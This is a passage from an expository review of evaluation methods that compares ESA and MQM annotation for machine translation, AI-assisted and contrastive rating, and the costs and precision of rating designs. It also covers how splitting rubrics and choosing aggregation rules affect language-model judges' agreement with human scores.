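ESA is an attempt to rank systems reliably at a lower cost than MQM. Raters mark errors without classifying them, then give an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on translations by 12 systems and one human from WMT's 2023 English–German round, using 207 segments from each. Bilingual speakers and translators used ESA, and experienced MQM annotators repeated the MQM evaluation. WMT's original MQM annotations served as the reference.

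Each segment has 13 translations, which gives 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs of systems. ESA and the repeat of MQM each matched the reference order for 74 of those pairs (94.9 percent).

ESA raters mark errors and then give an overall score. These overall scores ranked the systems better than scores calculated from the same raters' marks with MQM's formula. The overall scores also did better on individual segments. In the first of two ESA runs, the rank correlation with the reference was .23 for the overall scores and .17 for the formula. In the second, it was .25 and .24.

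Better weights would not have fixed the formula. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best matched the raters' own scores and found that a major error should count 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the usual 5. The problem is more likely that any such formula treats all major errors alike. The number of major errors correlated −.52 with the overall score, so it explains only about 27 percent of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, but a rater can also consider how bad each error is and whether two marked errors have the same cause.

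This hybrid produces a ranking and a record of errors from the same reading. Raters base the score on the errors they find, and they decide how much those errors matter just after reading the text. Nobody has to design a formula or teach raters a long list of error categories.

The experiment doesn't show how much the marking helped. ESA matched the reference better than WMT's earlier plain scores did, but those scores came from different raters. Professionals in Freitag's study produced a good ranking without marking anything, so a fair test would have the same people score half the segments with marking and half without.

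### ESA's speed and agreement

The median time per segment, pooled over all raters, was 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM. Averaging each rater's median instead gives 34 and 49 seconds. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA rating cost a little over a third as much as an MQM rating.

Segment scores from the two groups of ESA raters had a correlation of .48, compared with .28 between the repeat of MQM and WMT's original. Differences in software and document order may have lowered the MQM figure. Raters who repeated their own work two months later were not very consistent under either protocol. ESA had a higher ordinary correlation (.40 to .19), but MQM had a higher rank correlation (.21 to .15). The system rankings held up because averaging over hundreds of segments removes most of this noise.

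Averaging does not improve a list of specific errors in this way. The first group of ESA raters marked 0.45 errors per segment and the MQM experts 0.53, while WMT's original annotators had marked 3.37. ESA's marks overlapped with 29 percent of the errors in the reference. When the MQM experts repeated their work, 29 percent of the errors overlapped with one they had marked before, and 12 percent also had the same severity and category. Quick annotation was therefore enough to rank the systems but would have given a developer a very incomplete list of errors.

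### AI suggestions and second looks

Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, so a model could do the first search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) repeated the ESA experiment but had a tool based on GPT-4 mark likely errors first. Raters could change, delete or add marks before giving their scores. The average time fell from 58 to 52 seconds per segment, and from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error.

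The drop in time per error overstates the improvement, because it came mainly from dividing the time by more errors. Raters finished with 1.63 marked errors per segment instead of 0.45, mostly because the tool had suggested so many.

Needing fewer ratings may save more. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 assisted ratings give as stable a ranking as 2,500 unassisted ones, which at the average times means 29 hours instead of 40. Agreement between raters also rose, from a rank correlation of .38 to .53. But raters who see the same suggestions can make the same mistakes, which raises agreement and stability without making the scores more accurate. The assisted evaluation ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first, as did the GPT-4 tool for suggesting errors on its own, so the researchers recommend using different models for translating and for suggesting errors.

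To test whether raters were still reading carefully, they also planted errors that the tool did not mark. Raters marked 71 percent of these errors with AI assistance and 56 percent without it. However, with assistance they scored the damaged translation below the original in only 76 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent without it.

MQM annotators can review existing marks too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators revised annotations by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system. When they reviewed their own work, they deleted about a tenth of the marks and added 30 to 41 percent more, so the main benefit was finding errors they had missed.

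In English–German, two independent sets of annotations agreed on how two translations compared 57 percent of the time after one pass, and 66 percent after both sets had received a second pass. In Chinese–English, agreement rose from 53 to 57 percent. A second pass means paying for more labor, and the comparison doesn't show whether a second pass is better than averaging two independent ratings.

Starting from automatic marks also brought raters' annotations closer to the twice-checked ones, and took 2 percent less time in English–German and 12 percent less in Chinese–English. But some raters trusted the existing marks too much. When Riley and colleagues added false errors to one document in each language pair, raters left 13 percent of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 percent in English–German, and one rater left 79 percent. Planting a few false errors is a cheap way to find raters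 who accept marks without checking them.

### Several translations at once

Raters who judge ten translations of one paragraph separately have to read the original ten times. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested showing raters several translations side by side, while raters still marked and scored each one separately. Professional translators rated English–Japanese translations that nine machine systems and a human had produced for 97 segments.

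| Translations on screen | Seconds per translation | Errors marked per translation | Average gap between two raters' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

Rating three translations at a time took 31 percent less time per translation than rating one at a time, and the two raters' scores were closest together with three. Part of the time saved may come from less thorough work, since raters marked fewer errors. They were also slightly less consistent when they rated the same translation again.

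The baseline is the new protocol's one-at-a-time version, which has longer guidelines than ordinary ESA. In a smaller test, those guidelines raised the time per segment from 151.0 to 167.3 seconds and brought raters' scores closer together. If ordinary ESA would have been faster by the same proportion in the main test, showing three translations at once would save closer to a quarter of the time.

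Raters scored a translation about half a point lower on average when they saw a stronger one beside it. That drop is small, but only 0.6 points separated the top two systems when raters saw three translations at a time. Grouping translations at random keeps the effect from consistently hurting one system.

WMT adopted the contrastive protocol for its 2026 human evaluation. *In the Blind* (2026), by a participant in that round, counts 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 error spans in the published data, which covers 48 systems. None of the errors has a category. WMT thus spent its money on annotating many outputs, and anyone who needs the errors categorized must do it themselves.

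The timings from the English–Japanese test can be used to estimate roughly how long WMT's evaluation took. At 53.7 seconds per item, it would have taken about 1,500 hours. But WMT's raters marked 5.5 errors per item, far more than in the test, and at 35.3 seconds per error it would have taken about 5,500 hours.

### What ten hours of a physician's time buys

The physicians who rated clinical answers for Bologna and colleagues took 239.3 seconds for a whole answer (coarse rating) and 459.8 seconds for its sentences (fine rating). Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which buys about 150 coarse ratings or 78 fine ones. If each answer gets one rating, the uncertainty in a system's average is

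standard error = √(variance per answer / number of answers)

The two methods are equally precise when

fine variance / 78 = coarse variance / 150

so the fine variance can be at most 78/150, or 52 percent, of the coarse variance. In terms of standard deviation, the limit is 72 percent. If coarse scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, fine scores need one of 0.22 or less for the extra time to pay off in precision.

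This condition is hard to meet because finer rating can reduce only rater noise, not the real differences between answers. If the coarse ratings have a reliability of .6, real differences make up 60 percent of their variance, so even a noise-free fine rating would exceed the 52 percent limit. Fine rating can give the more precise estimate only if the reliability of coarse rating is below .52, assuming that both methods measure the same quality on the same scale.

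The clinical ratings may not meet that assumption, because the physicians' own answers scored close to the maximum for correctness when raters judged sentences but not when they judged whole answers. Scores near the maximum have little room to vary, so their variance can be low even if the method has become worse at telling good answers from bad. A fairer comparison would divide the difference between two systems' average scores by the standard error of that difference. If both systems answer the same questions, the standard error should be based on the variance of the score differences on each question, because a hard question lowers both systems' scores.

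Precision is only one reason to choose a method. A hospital that needs to find a dangerous sentence in an answer would have to pay for fine-grained rating regardless of how it affects the average.

### More outputs, more raters or more aspects?

Suppose there is money for 150 ratings of one system. Rating *n* answers with *k* raters each gives its average a variance of

real variance / *n* + noise variance / (*nk*)

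Since *nk* is fixed at 150, dividing the ratings differently doesn't change the second term, and the first is smallest when every rating goes to a new answer. With a real variance of .6 and a noise variance of .4, one rating for each of 150 answers gives a standard error of .082. Three ratings for each of 50 answers give a standard error of .121, which is about 48% larger.

Freitag and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by resampling their MQM data. With 900 ratings, the ranking was most accurate when they rated only three consecutive sentences per document and so covered more documents. Rating the same sentences from every system helped further, as did having the same person rate them. WMT's 2026 annotations are also spread widely, with only 19 percent of segment-system pairs annotated more than once.

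MQM can still require many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that each system needs 951 ratings in English–German and 3,720 in Chinese–English to reach an expected rank correlation of .9 with the full results. At 49 seconds per rating, ten systems would take about 130 hours in English–German and 510 in Chinese–English. Both totals are probably too low, because the MQM experts who worked at that speed marked few errors.

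Second raters are worth paying for when outputs are scarce, or when each output's score matters in itself, as it does for a student's essay. Measuring directly how far raters agree also requires second raters, but usually only for a random subset of outputs.

The cost of annotation need not rise in proportion to the number of aspects, because a rater can read an answer once and score several aspects. Suppose reading takes 90 seconds and each score takes 20. In ten hours, a rater can give one overall score to about 327 outputs, or four aspect scores to about 212. Scoring the four aspects in separate passes to limit the halo effect means reading every answer four times, which reduces the number of outputs to about 82.

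Evaluating more aspects also raises the chance of a false finding. If an evaluator compares two equally good systems on five independent aspects, with a 5 percent risk of a false difference on each, the risk of at least one false difference is 23 percent. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each aspect, lowering its risk to 1 percent. The evaluator then needs about 50 percent more outputs to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Including an aspect that nobody will act on therefore raises the cost of measuring the useful ones.

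### Savings from partial annotation

Some outputs need little or no human attention. In the AI-assisted ESA experiment, the tool found no errors in 24 percent of segments, and the raters left nearly nine in ten of these unmarked. Giving the full 24 percent a score of 100 without showing them to raters would have reversed the order of only one pair of systems. But raters would then never see any errors in those segments that the tool systematically misses.

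Another option is to collect overall scores for everything and aspect scores for a random subset. The evaluator uses the subset to learn how clarity, say, relates to the overall score, and then adjusts the average clarity score for how the subset differs from the whole. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores, the variance of the adjusted average is about

clarity variance × ((1 − *r*²) / subset size + *r*² / total size)

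If raters give 1,000 outputs an overall score and also score 100 of them for clarity, and the two scores correlate at .8, the estimated average clarity score is about as precise as one from 236 clarity ratings alone. Halo doesn't undermine this calculation, because the goal is to estimate the average the raters would have given if they had scored every output for clarity. But that average includes any halo in their clarity scores.

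Evaluators can also spend less on weak systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the next system to rate based on the results so far. In one version, the chance of choosing a system is inversely proportional to its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48 percent of the ratings and the others get 24, 16 and 12 percent. The researchers prove that this allocation is best if ratings are equally noisy for all systems and the importance of placing a system correctly falls with the square of its rank. WMT planned a similar scheme for 2026, in which raters would see weaker systems less and less often.

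Systems with fewer ratings may have been rated on easier or harder segments than other systems. To correct for this, the method can treat each score as the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and noise, and use the first two to fill in the missing scores. But this model has no term for a system that is good at news and bad at speech, so the filled-in scores would hide the kind of weakness a profile should show. Concentrating ratings on the leading systems also gives the fewest annotations to the weakest ones, whose developers may have the most errors to find.

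## Does splitting the rubric help when the judge is a language model?

Splitting the rubric sometimes brings a judge model's scores closer to human ones and sometimes moves them further away. Scoring each aspect in a separate call tends to reduce halo, but the scores can still be wrong. Much of the effect depends on which text the judge breaks up and on whether the human raters penalize answers for omissions.

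### Four ways to ask

Take the reply about the blue sky and red sunsets, which wrongly said that light crosses less air at sunset. A developer could have a judge model grade it in any of these ways:

1. One holistic call. The prompt contains the question, the reply and a rubric, and the judge returns one score. The rubric may name correctness, clarity and completeness, but the judge decides how much each one counts.
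2. All aspects in one call. The judge reads the same material and returns a score for each aspect. If the developer also wants a single number, a program combines the scores by a fixed rule.
3. One call per aspect. The developer sends the question and the reply again for every aspect, each time with only that aspect's part of the rubric. The judge never sees its other scores.
4. Breaking a text into claims. The judge lists the claims in the reply, such as "sunset light crosses less air", and checks each one against a reference answer. Alternatively, it lists the claims in the reference answer and checks whether the reply contains them.

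The two versions of the last design catch different faults. Suppose the reply had explained the blue sky correctly but never mentioned sunsets. A judge checking a list of the reply's claims would find no errors. If it instead looked in the reply for each of the reference's claims, it would find that the explanation of sunsets was missing.

Researchers use "holistic" for both of the first two designs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, for example, a judge that reads the whole rubric "holistically" still returns a separate verdict on every item. Findings about holistic judging therefore don't always concern single scores.

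### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared a holistic call with both versions of the claims design and with a combination of the two. The judge labeled each answer as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. Each design used a single call, the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. Three judge models used all four designs, and a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used only the holistic call and the claims version that splits the answer.

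Zhang constructed the labels from existing benchmarks instead of collecting human ratings. Each dataset had 200 questions with two answers each, or 400 rows. One answer was an exact copy of the reference and was labelled supported. ASQA's questions are ambiguous and so have several correct answers. Its other answer covered only the first half of those correct answers and was labelled partially supported. Zhang did the same with QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers. In TruthfulQA, the other answer was false, typically a common misconception, and was labelled unsupported.

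These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Design | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | ASQA accuracy (%) | QAMPARI accuracy (%) | Tokens per call, ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.75 | 56.50 | 92.75 | 475 |
| Holistic | 96.75 | 72.00 | 99.75 | 410 |
| Split the reference | 97.25 | 93.25 | 99.50 | 526 |
| Split both | 98.00 | 80.25 | 98.75 | 701 |

On ASQA, the four judges scored 7.25 to 15.5 points higher with the holistic call than when they split the answer, and the holistic call used fewer tokens. Three judges scored 12.5 to 21.25 points higher when they split the reference than with the holistic call, but splitting the reference used 28 to 29 percent more tokens. Half the rows were exact copies, so a judge that called everything supported would have scored 50 percent. GPT-4.1 did little better than that when it split the answer. It recognized only 16 percent of the half-complete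 answers as partial, compared with 87 percent when it split the reference.

On QAMPARI, the holistic call was already more than 99 percent accurate, so splitting the reference barely improved accuracy, and it used 63 to 69 percent more tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic call, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges. This makes sense because a misconception contradicts the reference, and a judge that checks each claim should find the contradiction.

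A judge that splits an answer into parts and checks each one can overlook a missing answer, because an omission contradicts nothing. The physicians who rated clinical answers one sentence at a time had the same difficulty, since they had no sentence on which to record an omission. The prompts' wording could also have contributed to the gap, because Zhang's holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main splitting prompt did not. But when Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt and tested it on 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6's accuracy stayed at 78 percent, while three holistic prompts scored 88 to 94 percent.

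### What the constructed labels reward

Zhang's labels favor splitting the reference on ASQA, because that design checks for the half of the answer that Zhang removed. A person might not mark the shorter answers down. Zhang relabelled 60 rows by hand, including ten of the half-complete ASQA answers, and considered nine of those ten fully supported. One answer correctly gave the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out its earlier passage, which the reference also covered.

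The ranking of designs reversed with the hand labels. Splitting the answer came first for all three judges and splitting the reference came last, although only three or four rows separated first from last. One person assigned the labels and may have known the judges' verdicts, so the labels are weak evidence of what people in general would prefer. But they show that the choice between "correct" and "complete" can decide which design ranks first.

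In a test with 100 answers written by models, when the judges split the reference, they accepted only 16 to 38 percent of the answers as fully supported. Some answers were probably incomplete, but a good answer rarely repeats everything in a particular reference. An evaluator who uses this design should first remove from the reference anything that an answer can reasonably omit.

### One call or many

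In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human raters. For instruction following, they used 250 responses from a benchmark called InfoBench. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and had also answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and human scores of the same kind:

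| What the judge was asked for | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | .536 | .470 |
| Checklist, one call per item | .464 | .445 |
| Checklist, all items in one call | .167 | .166 |

The first row has a different target from the other two. Even the experts' own overall scores correlated at only .534 with their checklist results. The figures of .536 and .464 therefore show only that GPT-4o matched people somewhat better on overall scoring, not that an overall score is the better measure of how well a response follows instructions.

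The two checklist rows share a target, and the difference between them is large and statistically significant. Huynh and colleagues found that judges given all the items in one prompt leaned heavily towards "yes". With separate calls, the mix of answers was much closer to the human one.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the aggregation rule also hurt the checklists' performance. The rule takes the share of "yes" answers, which gives every requirement equal weight, while a person giving an overall score may care far more about some requirements than others. This difference could well explain why checklist results and overall scores disagree, but it can't explain the drop from .464 to .167, because the rule was the same in both cases.

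The collapse did not recur on three sets of school essays. Having GPT-4o score all the aspects in one call instead of separate calls never changed its agreement with people on any aspect by more than .05, and sometimes raised it. Adding three scored examples and some context usually improved agreement more. On word choice in one set, for instance, agreement rose from .452 to .554.

Overall scores did not consistently beat aspect scores on the essays either. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o with separate calls agreed with people better on four of five aspects than on the overall score, where agreement was .437. In the other two sets, it agreed better on the overall score than on any aspect. Huynh and colleagues point out that the overall rubric for the argumentative essays was unusually complicated. But even on those essays, Llama agreed with people best on the overall score, so a complicated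 rubric doesn't always favor splitting. The human overall and aspect scores also came from different groups of raters, whose rubrics covered slightly different qualities.

The aggregation rule matters for the essays too. To compare overall scores with profiles, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one, which is called Pareto dominance. Under this rule, one stray aspect score is enough to stop an essay from counting as better.

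### The same test with newer judges

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are models from 2024. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a similar comparison from September 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a rubric item, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human labels. They saw either one item per call or a text's whole rubric at once.

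Each judge was tested on nine sets of texts from the benchmarks, for a total of 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed clearly in only four. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English, Luna and Gemini were about 6 points more accurate with the whole rubric. With the whole rubric, Luna was 5.3 points less accurate on long answers to questions, and Gemini was 4.5 points less accurate on general assistant replies. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In 16 other comparisons, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

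Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages suggest. Repeating a whole-rubric request changed 14 percent of Luna's verdicts, while switching between whole-rubric and single-item calls changed about 23 percent on the same texts. The changes mostly cancelled out over thousands of verdicts, but they would matter to a student whose grade depends on one essay.

Putting everything in one call did a lot of harm on InfoBench and little here, possibly because the judges produced their scores differently. The newer judges reason before they answer and wrote an explanation for each verdict, whereas Huynh and colleagues calculated scores from the probabilities that GPT-4o and Llama gave to each possible answer. The measure of agreement may also play a part, since a judge that always answers "yes" can be accurate when most human answers are "yes", but it can't rank responses. This difference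 in measures is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the newer judges' verdicts were on graded scales.

### What the extra calls cost

Suppose the question and answer together take *T* tokens, and the instructions, reasoning and verdict for each aspect take *A*. For *k* aspects,

tokens in one call = *T* + *kA*

tokens in separate calls = *k*(*T* + *A*)

With five aspects, a *T* of 600 and an *A* of 100, separate calls use 3,500 tokens, or 3.2 times the 1,100 used by a single call. If the judge reasons at more length and *A* is 400, they use 5,000 tokens, or 1.9 times the single call's 2,600. Rereading the answer adds proportionally fewer tokens when the judge writes more about each aspect.

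The actual bills fit this pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging one item at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Luna's bill rose from $1.01 to $1.84. Output tokens made up most of each bill, and two providers charged less for the opening instructions repeated in every prompt. The cost ratio was higher for texts with many items. On dialogues with ten items each, separate calls cost about 2.5 times as much for Gemini.

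### RAND's five grading methods

RAND, an American research organization, tested a wider range of methods in April 2026. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared judge models with human experts on school essays (PERSUADE), attempts to get harmful help from chatbots (HarmBench), answers to specialized biology questions (BioTAQ) and AI agents' attempts to order DNA sequences (TwistDNA). They tried five methods:

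- a single rubric, which is a holistic call
- metaprompting, where a model first rewrites the rubric
- a list of items, each judged yes or no in its own call and then added up
- criteria decomposition, where a model turns the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- DSPy, software that adjusts the prompt automatically

The summary credits the single rubric with cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the baselines for that figure were weaker judge models that also used a single rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better judge and says nothing about splitting. The full results do allow a comparison of methods. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

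| Test | Split method | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, single rubric | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Criteria decomposition | .134 | .136 | .129 | .167 |
| HarmBench | Criteria decomposition | .098 | .235 | .146 | .251 |
| BioTAQ | List of items | .120 | .144 | .175 | .148 |
| TwistDNA | List of items | .038 | .086 | .105 | .131 |

With all five judge models, criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric on both tests, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. But splitting the rubric wasn't the only change, because OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criteria and an algorithm chose their weights using 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method fitted those examples too closely. A rubric split and weighted by experts might have done better.

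The list of items is a fairer test of splitting. On BioTAQ, where experts had written between 1 and 22 items for each question, the list reduced the error for the three smaller judge models and increased it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The error fell most for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from .263 to .155. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend the single rubric by default, but suggest trying a list with small models or many items. The advice about small models rests on only 48 biology answers, and on TwistDNA the list increased the error for all five models.

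### Good overall scores, poor aspect scores?

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five openly available models on nearly 40,000 essays and found that a judge's agreement with people on overall scores did not guarantee similar agreement on individual aspects. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an agreement of .60 on overall scores but averaged .32 on the six aspects of ELLIPSE and .41 on the three aspects of another collection, DREsS.

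The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. In terms of averages and spreads,

kappa = 2 × covariance / (human variance + model variance + average difference²)

Consistent harshness therefore lowers kappa even if the model puts the essays in the right order. We can estimate how much this matters by removing the average difference from the formula. Llama's grammar scores had a standard deviation of 0.54, the human scores had one of 0.69, and Llama was 1.04 points harsher on average. Its kappa of .203 would become

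.203 × (0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04²) / (0.69² + 0.54²) ≈ .49

The same calculation for all six aspects of ELLIPSE gives:

| Aspect | Kappa | Llama's average difference from human scores | Kappa without that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | .57 | −0.12 | .58 |
| Syntax | .41 | −0.48 | .54 |
| Vocabulary | .28 | −0.55 | .43 |
| Phraseology | .25 | −0.74 | .45 |
| Conventions | .22 | −1.05 | .52 |
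| Grammar | .20 | −1.04 | .49 |

Most of the shortfall on grammar and conventions thus comes from harshness, not from an inability to tell good essays from bad. The corrected figures are also close to those for human raters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the human raters of a sample of ELLIPSE essays agreed with their colleagues' average score at about .50, though on a coarser scale.

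Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the average difference from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. Five essays were enough to detect the model's harshness on grammar, but a precise correction would need more. They suggest that the model may have held the writers to a native speaker's standard because the prompts never said the writers were still learning English.

Harshness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. On the content of the DREsS essays, Llama's average score was within 0.2 points of the human average, but kappa was only .39. Comparisons with the kappa of .60 for overall scores are also unreliable, because the overall scores came from a third collection, written by American schoolchildren, and no essay in the study had both overall and aspect scores.

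The best amount of detail in the rubric also differed. Full descriptions of the score levels raised Llama's agreement on overall scores from .53 to .60, but on ELLIPSE they lowered it from .32 to .24 compared with a bare list of aspect names. The detailed prompt defined five levels for each of six aspects, and Kucia and colleagues think the model had difficulty applying so many definitions at once. The newer judges' results on ELLIPSE don't fit this explanation very well, because two of them did better with the whole rubric in one prompt. Both also scored these essays lower than people did, and including the whole rubric made them less harsh.

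### What the rubric demands

All these comparisons change how a judge receives its rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the rubric as well. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses and prepared 24 correct reports on them, plus 48 reports with one flaw each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the reports using either six handwritten checks or twelve written by another Claude model. It received them as a checklist, as a single paragraph, or as a set of scales from 1 to 5. The table shows what percentage of the correct reports passed:

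| Checks | Checklist | Paragraph | Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Twelve model-written | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Every version caught all the flawed reports, but the model-written checks were far worse at recognizing good work. Nearly all the wrongful failures came from requirements that were not part of the task, such as recommending a fix. Switching the judge to Claude Haiku or Claude Opus changed the results for either checklist by only about four points.

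The comparison favors the handwritten checks, because the person who wrote them knew which weaknesses the reports had to cover. All three judges came from one company, so the results may also understate how much judges differ. Even so, the effect of content is large enough to cast doubt on any comparison where a model wrote the split rubric, as in RAND's criteria decomposition. Asking a model to improve a rubric can also make it worse. After Claude reviewed and revised the handwritten checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent.

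With no checks, the three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed 75 to 100 percent of the reports that had missed a weakness. As with Zhang's judges when they split the answer, nothing prompted them to look for omissions. A holistic call therefore needs to state what a complete answer contains.

The format did matter in one experiment. Asgari and colleagues had Sonnet apply ten general checks to answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether each text was faithful to its sources. Sonnet passed 41 percent of the faithful texts when the checks were a checklist and 75 percent when they were written as a paragraph. A single "no" on the checklist failed a text. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 percent of good texts, independently of the others, only .95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, will pass them all. A judge that reads the checks as a paragraph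 can pass a text despite one doubtful inference.

The difference therefore comes more from how the answers were combined than from splitting the rubric. In another test with the security reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed a model-written checklist from 5.6 to 69.4 percent, without changing any of the judge's answers.

### How much the judge matters

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects scores, using 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and then graded all of them. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2 percent. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones.

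Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. One judge's scores had a reliability of .880 with the full rubric and .888 without the criteria and level descriptions. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to .628 and raised scores by 7 percent of full marks.

This seems to contradict Asgari and colleagues, whose results depended almost entirely on the criteria. But Lin's criteria came from the same examiners as the official answers and probably added little to them, while the model-written security checks added new requirements. In both studies, the scores depended on what the judge had been told a good answer contains, whether through a list of criteria or a reference answer.

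Lin's result is limited evidence about splitting the rubric. Half of the 12 questions had only one criterion, and three had no official answer. No human marker scored the answers, so the judges could all have been consistently wrong. The judges also gave all six models' essays nearly identical marks, with or without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Lin's conclusion applies to writing quality.

### When judges agree on the ranking

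The strongest evidence for splitting comes from *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judge models from different companies scored the responses in two ways. They gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, with a checklist for guidance, and separately answered every checklist item in one call. With single scores, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With checklists they agreed on 14, and after the researchers filtered the items, all three judges agreed on all 16.

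The perfect agreement is weaker evidence than the 14 matching places without filtering, because the filters removed 35 percent of the items, including any that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, and the researchers then tested the ranking on the same 16 models. Even with single scores, the average rank correlation between judges was .986, so they disagreed mostly about the order of neighboring models.

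On a scale from 1 to 10, each judge has to decide what deserves a 7, which may be why the format mattered more here than with the security reports. When Asgari and colleagues replaced their checks with a general five-point scale and counted only a 5 as a pass, their judges also applied different standards. Haiku passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent.

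But the judges' agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare it with human ratings. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists after reading sample answers that it, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model had produced. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the 16 models ranked. If the checklists favored the style of those two models, all three judges would have favored it too.

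*Prosa* also put all the items in one call, the design that did badly on InfoBench. The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues compared individual responses, each with a handful of requirements, so a few wrong answers could change the order. *Prosa* combined about 8,400 verdicts per model after filtering, and at that scale random errors largely cancel out. A judge's tendency to answer "yes" would also barely affect the ranking if it raised every model's score by a similar amount. Scoring a new model this way costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, or roughly a fifth of a cent per conversation.

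## How can a profile be turned into one number?

*Prosa*'s judges answered thousands of checklist items, but they ranked models only because the researchers averaged the answers. Anyone who wants one number from a profile needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining the scores, and reasonable rules can pick different winners. Suppose raters score two systems from 1 to 5, and the averages come out like this:

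| | Correctness | Clarity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| System B | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Neither system Pareto-dominates the other, since A is better on correctness and B on clarity and novelty. The winner therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Winner | Can strength make up for weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, equal weights | 3.60 | 3.93 | B | Yes, at a fixed rate |
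| Weighted mean, 60% on correctness | 4.00 | 3.96 | A | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | 3.52 | 3.93 | B | Partly |
| Minimum | 2.8 | 3.6 | B | No |
| Correctness gate at 4.5, then mean | 3.60 | Fails | A | Only among systems that pass |
| Lexicographic order, correctness first | 4.6 | 4.0 | A | No |
| Error penalties | −13 | −17 | A | Only by having fewer errors of another kind |

### How each rule works

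The weighted mean multiplies each aspect's score *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an extra point for clarity cancels out a missing point for correctness, however low correctness has fallen. Now give correctness a weight of *w* and split the rest equally. A leads by 0.6 on correctness and trails by 0.8 on each of the other aspects, so A wins when

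0.6*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is more than about 57 percent.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights,

score = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃)^(1/3)

and with unequal weights, each weight becomes the exponent of its own aspect's score. Strength still makes up for weakness, but gains on a weak aspect count for more. For A, a small gain in novelty is worth 4.6/2.8, or about 1.6 times, as much as the same gain in correctness. A zero on any aspect makes the whole score zero.

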